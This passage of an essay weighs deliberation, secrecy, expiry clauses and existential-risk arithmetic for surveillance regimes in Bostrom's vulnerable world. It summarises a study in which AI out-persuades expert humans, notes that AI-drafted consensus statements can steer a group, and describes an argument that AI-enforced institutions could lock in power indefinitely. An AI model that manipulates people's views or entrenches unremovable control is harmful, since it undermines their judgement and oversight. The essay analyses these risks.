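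These proposals resemble the council's main demands, but it is hard to say how much the council contributed. The Court of Appeal had already found "fundamental deficiencies" in the law in August 2020, before the council finished its work. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) mentions a ten-week public consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults and discussions with under-represented groups. Ministers also had their own reasons for wanting a law. When opening the consultation, the Home Office said it wanted rules that would allow use "at significantly greater scale", and the government has paid £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

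The plan is not yet law, and the bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he asked what "necessity and proportionality" would mean in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Scottish government, by contrast, intends to settle whether police use is lawful before any deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

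Citizens' panels can change the law when their work leads directly to a decision. In 2017 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members, recommended allowing abortion. The government called a referendum for May 2018, and 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban. Nobody had promised to put the recommendations of SurPRISE or the biometrics council to a vote.

### An AI that looks for agreement

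Each Birmingham summit needed about 40 staff for just over 100 participants, who each received a £100 voucher. Holding the same one-day event for all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults would take about 20 million days of staff time and £5.5 billion in vouchers. If AI could run the discussions, far more people could take part.

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested on more than 5,000 people in Britain and described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. One AI model drafts several statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. The system presents the statement likely to win the widest support, then revises it in response to the members' criticism.

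About 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a review from January 2026, reports that groups were less divided after the process, that people approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and that a representative British sample produced similar shifts. Tessler and colleagues thought the system was promising mainly because it is quick, fair and easy to scale up.

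At first the system weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the round of criticism it gave minorities extra weight. That might help a lone specialist who has noticed a dangerous line of research, though it would equally help someone whose warning is unfounded.

Critics object to the Habermas Machine's goal of producing consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's (2025) argument that the machine misapplies Habermas, because he doesn't think discussion should be organised for that purpose. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that engineers make political choices when they decide what the system should maximise, what data to train it on and how to combine opinions.

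Agreement is also weak evidence that a decision is good. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants and looks only for common ground among people who are already informed. A group that believes 99 per cent accuracy is enough would probably get a well-written statement saying so, and would endorse it. Researchers could test the quality of a group's conclusions by asking a question with a checkable answer, such as how many innocent people a certain detector would flag, and comparing the joint statement with members' first opinions. Moshman and Geil's experiment on a logic puzzle measured something similar for groups without AI.

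Other systems work on a larger scale. Pol.is, which Taiwan's government used in 2015 when deciding how to regulate Uber, asks people to vote on one another's short statements and shows which groups of people agree. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit, since people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

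Having an AI represent people in deliberations about surveillance would remove much of the reason for deliberating. In Birmingham, almost half the participants changed their attitude during the day, and 79 per cent said they had learned something new. An AI that represented their opinions from that morning would have missed those changes, and the people it represented would not have heard the other side's reasons.

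### An AI that tries to win

Someone who wants more surveillance, or none, could also use AI to influence the discussion. Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI out-persuaded professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the human experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

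The AI was more persuasive because it could supply more information faster. After the experts had practised against it, they could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This suggests that citizens' panels should limit how fast and how much any AI adviser may write. The drawback is that panels also need information, and the council that asked for 99 per cent accuracy would have benefited from more of it.

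Requiring the AI to be accurate would help, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, but it would not make the AI fair. An AI working for a camera manufacturer could list a hundred true stories of criminals the police had caught and never mention false alarms. A panel would need an opposing AI with an equal chance to reply, much as SurPRISE's films included experts from both sides.

Such safeguards work only where somebody organises the debate. Nobody guarantees each side a turn in an ordinary election or referendum, so AI persuasion is most dangerous there, especially if one side has a far better AI.

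The two kinds of AI may also be hard to tell apart. The Habermas Machine chooses statements that it predicts people will endorse, and the groups that used it became less divided. That may be partly because people heard one another's reasons and partly because the statements were skilfully worded. Whoever controls the drafting has influence even if the system never argues for a side.

### Rules that nobody outside could read

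The American government's new controls on advanced AI models show what can happen without public deliberation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order explicitly created no mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that mandatory licensing would have been unlawful without statutory authority.

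Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which do rest on a statute, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access too. The models returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become the "long-term default". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary in name only, and Lawfare reached a similar conclusion in October.

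The written framework was ready by 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The request included the framework's text, the names of its "trusted partners" and the government's legal authority for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

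The government could have good reasons for keeping some of this secret. Attackers might use a list of the abilities that worry the government to decide which ones to look for. But publishing the legal basis seems unlikely to help anybody build a weapon. This secrecy falls well short of Thompson's condition for justified secrecy, that people have openly discussed the decision to allow it.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to judge the government's motives. The administration cited security, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military uses of its models. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way. If officials had published criteria beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether the withdrawn models met them.

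To its credit, the American government acted fast. It made a company withdraw its models ten days after the order, while Britain has spent more than five years on a law about cameras that police already use. In an emergency like Bostrom's blogger scenario, though, ten days might be too slow. The measure also targeted only a few companies and required no monitoring of the public. Neither the speed nor the narrow targeting required secrecy, because Congress could have debated and published the criteria before anyone had to apply them.

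### Whether people accept the measures more

Deliberation seems to make people more selective about surveillance, but it doesn't reliably make them more favourable to it. In Birmingham, twice as many people moved against the technologies as moved towards them. But people who are worried about surveillance may still vote for it if they trust the limits. At the Swiss summits, 78 per cent agreed that surveillance technologies were eroding privacy. In September 2016, in a referendum forced by opponents, 65.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a law that gave the intelligence service new powers but required a court and ministers to approve the most intrusive measures. The summit participants and the voters were different groups, so this shows only that worry and approval can exist together in one country.

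If people's trust in the agencies decides whether they accept security powers, a government could gain more by behaving well than by holding more meetings. In Birmingham only 12 to 16 per cent believed that the agencies did not abuse their power, and one group asked how many interceptions had taken place and what good they had done. Meetings can't build that trust if the agencies refuse to answer such questions.

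The effects on participants also don't spread to everybody else. In a survey by the ICO, Britain's data regulator, 63 per cent of people were comfortable with police use of facial recognition. Most of them had never spent a day on the subject, and they might become more or less comfortable if they did. A panel's approval is therefore weak evidence that the public would tolerate something as intrusive as a freedom tag.

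### Whether the measures become narrower

Citizens who deliberate ask for narrower powers. SurPRISE's participants mostly wanted strict limits, and the biometrics council wanted restrictions on how long organisations keep data and who may share it. Governments are much slower to adopt such limits, and they may use new safeguards to justify using the technology more widely. If Britain's new rules were to halve the number of people each facial recognition van scans while the number of vans tripled, police would scan 50 per cent more people than before.

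The clearest case of public debate reducing a security power is the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Few people outside the government knew about the programme until Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a secret court order in June 2013. Two years of debate followed, during which the oversight board published critical findings on the programme. In June 2015 Congress passed a law that left the records with the phone companies and required officials to request them using a specific search term, such as a phone number. The debate worked partly because the public knew what the programme did, and they knew only because Snowden had broken the law.

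Narrower security powers are not always safer. People who deliberate tend to prefer surveillance of specific suspects. This would miss an unknown loner with a weapon that is easy to make, the kind of attacker the Panopticon is meant to catch. If Bostrom is right about such weapons, a well-run citizens' panel might choose a system that is fair and limited but too weak to stop that attacker. No panel has yet considered a scenario in which one missed attacker could kill billions, so nobody knows whether people would then change their minds about blanket monitoring.

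Congress had another reason to act in 2015. The legal authority for the telephone programme was about to expire, so the programme would have ended if Congress had done nothing.

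## Whether security measures could be temporary

People might accept Bostrom's measures more readily if the measures were temporary. A transitional security regime is a set of intrusive protective measures meant to end once the danger has passed. It makes sense only if the danger does pass and the people running the regime then give up their powers. An expiry date forces lawmakers to decide whether they still need a power, as Congress had to in 2015.

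### The existential hazard rate

The existential hazard rate is the chance per unit of time, such as a century, of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Devastation in Bostrom's sense need not be this severe, because survivors might recover. Bostrom mentions an existential version of his hypothesis, but his main version is about devastation.

If the rate stays at r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

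(1 − r)^n

and humanity survives for about 1/r centuries on average. At 5 per cent that is 20 centuries, and at 0.1 per cent it is 1,000.

The long-run level of risk matters most because it applies to every later century. If the risk is 5 per cent a century, removing all of it from this century adds only one century to humanity's average survival time, while permanently cutting it to 0.1 per cent adds 980. Even a tiny risk adds up. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”* gives the example of a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction every thousand years, which leaves humanity a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting a billion years.

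Surveillance that lowers the risk for a century or two is most valuable if it gives people time to lower the risk permanently.

### The time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was one in six. At that rate per century, humanity would last about six centuries on average, though Ord hopes it will last much longer. The time of perils hypothesis is that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The idea comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought people had become powerful faster than they had become wise. Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at one in 10,000 per century. By his estimates, nearly all the danger comes from what people do, so people could in principle remove it.

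The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall, lacks good support. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to estimate the value of reducing existential risk. His later paper *High risk, low reward* shows that this value depends heavily on future levels of risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century and an intervention cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk in later centuries never falls, the cut is worth a tenth of a century of human life. If it falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If it falls only after 50 centuries, the cut is again worth a tenth of a century.

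He compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of surviving and has good reason to invest in safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take today.

Thorstad's basic objection is that people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. He considers three reasons for expecting it to fall instead.

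Security measures might be temporary if humanity becomes wiser, which is the hope behind better collective reasoning. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise during this century. Thorstad finds that hope reasonable but thinks such moderate trends would fall far short of cutting the risk manyfold. Ord suggests that humanity could acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people came to care about everyone, and not only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. He also doubts that voters would tolerate a government much more patient than they are.

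The reply about unity is weaker than it looks, because 20 times as much reason to act could reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of 20. Two rival states that learned to trust each other might give up an arms race altogether. But Thorstad's pessimism seems right for easily weaponized technologies, because greater concern among everyone else doesn't change the few people who want to use them as weapons.

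Wealth might also lower the risk. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people who are already rich gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk rises at first and later falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties the risk to consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they rarely do for public goods. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests, without having checked, that the model's result depends mainly on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If so, the result for black balls depends on whether good defences are possible.

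The third suggestion is to settle other planets, which Ćirković has called the only viable route to long-term survival. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people against asteroids, but he expects an engineered disease to reach colonies within the solar system. The distances between stars might protect colonies in other star systems, but people will not be able to settle there for many millennia. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad on this point but shares some of his pessimism, suspecting that without "a real game-changer" humanity is "stuffed" in the long run.

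The best reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows the future risk per century. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 5 per cent. Average survival is then 118 centuries, and 100 of those come from the chance that the risk falls. A small chance of lasting safety justifies a lot of work on defences, but it is a poor reason to dismantle a protective regime, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger would remain.

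### Ten centuries under four policies

An example shows what is at stake in ending a surveillance regime. Suppose that without special measures the risk of existential catastrophe is 5 per cent per century. Surveillance cuts this to 1 per cent but adds a 2 per cent risk per century of a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Such a tyranny would permanently ruin humanity's future, so it counts as a loss, as extinction does.

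With no measures, a 5 per cent risk per century leaves a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten centuries (0.95 to the power of 10). A permanent regime with separate risks of 1 and 2 per cent per century raises the chance to 74 per cent, which is (0.99 × 0.98) to the power of 10. If the regime ends after two centuries, the chance is 93 per cent, provided people have by then built defences that cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per century. If the danger remains, the chance is 62 per cent, only slightly better than with no measures.

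The inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows their true values. The results also depend on whether people can recover from a tyranny, so the table uses three assumptions about recovery and gives the chance, under each, of getting through the ten centuries without a permanent loss.

| Policy | No tyranny ends | Half of tyrannies end | Every tyranny ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measures | 60% | 60% | 60% |
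| Permanent regime | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| Regime ended after two centuries, defences work | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Regime ended after two centuries, danger remains | 62% | 64% | 65% |

The last column leaves out the suffering of people who live under a tyranny before it ends.

The people deciding whether to end the regime won't know for certain whether the defences work. In the first column, ending the regime raises the chance of survival by about 13 percentage points if the defences work and lowers it by 11 if they don't, so ending it is the better bet if the defences are more than about 46 per cent likely to work. If half of tyrannies end, that threshold rises to about 73 per cent. If every tyranny ends, dismantling the regime never improves the chance of survival, and the case for doing it depends on the loss of privacy and freedom and the other harms of living under surveillance.

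Over longer periods, the permanent regime looks much worse. After 100 centuries, the chance of having avoided both disasters is 5 per cent with a permanent regime and 85 per cent with one that ended after two centuries because the defences worked.

### What could close a vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes between closing a vulnerability and stabilizing the world against it. Policing and global governance stabilize the world by moving it out of the semi-anarchic default condition, but this protection lasts only as long as they do. These measures can safely end only once the vulnerability is closed, meaning that the weapon itself is no longer a threat.

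Bostrom mentions two ways a vulnerability could end. There could be an affordable defence, such as clean air against an engineered disease, or technology could regress until nobody can make the weapon, which would probably mean that civilization had already collapsed. If neither happens, he calls the world permanently vulnerable. He thinks protective technology against nuclear weapons may be impossible, so an easy way to make them could leave the world in that condition.

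There is little hope that security measures could end because people had forgotten how to make the weapon. In the easy nukes story, survivors who rebuild civilization either remember how to make the bomb or rediscover it.

Closing one vulnerability also doesn't prevent new ones. A country that ended surveillance because it had good air filters would have no protection against a different kind of weapon invented 50 years later. The 93 per cent in the example assumes that no new dangerous technology raises the risk during the remaining eight centuries. If new dangers kept the average risk at 1 per cent a century instead of 0.1, the figure would be 87 per cent, which is still better than keeping the regime.

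### Laws with an expiry date

A government may keep its security powers even after the danger passes. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates let lawmakers use information they didn't have when they passed a law. In 2013, John Ip compared such clauses in several countries' counter-terrorism laws and found a mixed record.

The USA PATRIOT Act, signed in October 2001, shows how temporary powers can become permanent. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in March 2020, though officials could still use them in investigations that had begun earlier. One of the two was the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records.

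Britain took even longer to make its temporary powers permanent. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced it, called the powers draconian. The act needed regular renewal, and Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of its powers permanent, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict that prompted them.

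Expiry dates worked in some cases. In 2006 Britain's Parliament allowed police to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge, provided it renewed the power every year. In January 2011 the government let the limit fall back to 14 days. In Canada, opposition parties outvoted a minority government that wanted to renew two counter-terrorism powers in 2007. The powers lapsed, and the same government restored them six years later, when it had a majority.

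Regular review can also become a formality. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979. Congress didn't vote on ending any emergency until 2019.

### Section 702

The most recent test is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which authorises the programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad. The American oversight board found the programme useful in 2014. Congress created Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Earlier renewals lasted more than five years, according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025), but the 2024 one lasted only two.

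The programme also picks up messages that Americans exchange with foreigners, and critics want officials to get a warrant before searching for them. A proposal to require this failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie, according to the privacy company Proton. Congress made 56 other changes that year. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics disagreed two years later about what the resulting numbers showed.

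In April 2026 Congress twice extended the deadline for renewing Section 702 of FISA, first by ten days and then by about six weeks, according to The Washington Times (2026). The law expired on 12 June, even though the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The deadline had given opponents leverage. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, the campaign group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

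But the surveillance didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders a court has already approved stay in force until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Similarly, after a predecessor law expired in 2008, the court ruled that the government could still enforce instructions it had already given to companies. Two senior senators also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

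*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection under Section 702 can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. By late November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they wanted to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Section 702 may therefore end on schedule, or it may turn out to have lapsed only on paper for a few months.

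### After the pandemic

Most governments gave up their pandemic powers fairly quickly. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. The American public health emergency ended in May 2023.

Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, is closest to the surveillance that Bostrom has in mind. Officials had said they would use its data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government admitted that police could also get the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, Parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime. In February 2023 the government shut the system down and said it would delete all the data except what it needed for the murder case.

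Hungary's record is worse. In March 2020, its parliament let the government rule by decree without a time limit. The government later ended that emergency and declared new ones, and in May 2022 it switched the justification from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine.

Pandemic restrictions probably ended sooner than counter-terrorism powers because the restrictions burdened everybody every day and people could see infections, deaths and vaccination rates. Counter-terrorism powers mostly affect a few people, and the evidence for them is secret. It is also hard to tell whether a year without attacks means that the danger has passed or that the powers are working.

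Universal surveillance would burden everybody, as a lockdown does, and as with counter-terrorism, nobody could easily tell whether the danger was over. If it caught no plotters in 20 years, and would have caught any there were, we could conclude only that plots probably arise less often than about once in seven years. A rate just below that would still be far too high to go without protection against a weapon that could kill billions.

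### Institutions that don't age

Tyrannies have usually ended because the ruler died, the ruling group split, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. Spain held free elections 19 months after Francisco Franco's death in 1975. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do.

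They argue that human institutions drift from their goals because founders die and their successors understand those goals differently. Software can store an exact copy of a goal, or of a whole AI system that understands it. If a computer holds five copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most are corrupt at once is about one in 100,000, and the intact copies can repair the others. The institution could consult the original system whenever it was unsure how to interpret the goal.

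AI would also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution wouldn't depend on people who might change their minds. If it were more powerful than all its rivals combined, nobody outside could overthrow it either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

They claim this is feasible, but that doesn't mean anyone will do it. It also requires developers to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which they can't yet do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* goes further, arguing that events with extremely lasting effects, including the creation of institutions that AI enforces, are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people alive today. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares an AI-enforced constitution to a court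 that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and treat their answers as final.

If they are right, a surveillance regime that relied on such AI would belong in the first column of the table, where no tyranny ends, whereas most past tyrannies belong in the last column. So the AI that would make universal surveillance affordable also strengthens the case for ending that surveillance early.

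Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under one authority able to manage every risk. Such an authority would provide the global governance Bostrom describes, but it might be impossible to remove even after the danger had passed. In principle, its founders could have AI enforce an end date as strictly as any other rule. They would need to get the conditions right at the start, because an unchangeable end date would end the regime on schedule even if the danger remained.

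### Agreeing on the exit beforehand

Better collective reasoning could make it more likely that security measures end at the right time, mainly by helping people settle in advance what would count as the end of the danger. Smallpox eradication is a good model. The World Health Organization (WHO) required at least two years without a case in a region while teams kept searching, and independent commissions then checked the evidence. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980, and countries that were still vaccinating everybody soon stopped.

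The inequality for building a surveillance regime also gives a sensible condition for keeping one, which is that the risk it removes must be greater than the risk of tyranny it creates. In the ten-century example, the regime removes four-fifths of the danger and creates a 2 per cent risk of tyranny per century, so it should end once the danger without it falls below 2.5 per cent. The risk would only have to fall by half, far less than the manyfold drop that Thorstad thinks wisdom can't produce.

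Nobody can measure the danger precisely enough to tell when it has fallen below a set limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the danger from engineered pathogens was almost four times the superforecasters', so the two could easily fall on opposite sides of a limit. An exit condition should therefore depend on things that people who disagree about the danger can all check, such as the share of buildings with clean air, the time it takes to produce a vaccine, or how often teams contain a simulated outbreak. If a defence passed 300 realistic tests without failing, its failure rate would probably be below 1 per cent.

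Such conditions are easier to agree on early because nobody knows whom they will favour. Once the regime exists, its staff and suppliers have a reason to find new dangers. Officials could still meet a condition on paper or quietly redefine it, so somebody outside the agency should check whether the conditions are met and publish the results. That body would need access to secret evidence, as Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has.

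On 30 April 2026, the chair of the Senate intelligence committee and its leading Democrat asked officials to publish the court's latest order on Section 702 within 15 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order had still not appeared by 22 June, ten days after the law expired, so the public did not see it while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law.

Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) argues that expiry gives Congress a chance to take an active part in oversight, but only if lawmakers hold a real debate. Demand Progress, a campaign group, and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders not to put the renewal in must-pass legislation. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) quotes a lawyer who contrasts using must-pass legislation with openly debating and voting on reforms. A law could require a separate vote on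 each renewal, some months after the independent estimates appear, though a later legislature could repeal that requirement. An expiry date also changes the effect of a tied vote. The warrant requirement failed on a tie because changing the law required a majority, but a tie on renewing an expiring power ends that power.

Frequent reviews make an unnecessary security regime less likely to survive. If each review has only a 30 per cent chance of ending the regime because officials are reluctant, it has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years with one review and a 24 per cent chance with four. But frequent reviews also create more opportunities to end a regime that people still need. If each review had a 5 per cent chance of leading to that mistake, the chance of it happening at least once in 20 reviews over a century would be 64 per cent.

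Such a mistake does much less harm if people can correct it. In the example, ending the regime while the danger remains lowers the ten-century figure from 74 to 62 per cent. If people notice after a century and restore the regime, the figure falls only to 72 per cent. But to restore it quickly, they would have to keep the equipment, which brings back the danger of turnkey totalitarianism. With an agent like the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", people might not discover the mistake until the catastrophe, unless continued tests had shown that the defences were failing.

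In a permanently vulnerable world, the condition for ending the security measures would never be met, and reviews could only make the regime less dangerous. That would still be worth a great deal. If better oversight cut the risk of irreversible tyranny from 2 per cent per century to 0.5 per cent, a permanent regime's chance of lasting ten centuries without disaster would rise from 74 to 86 per cent.
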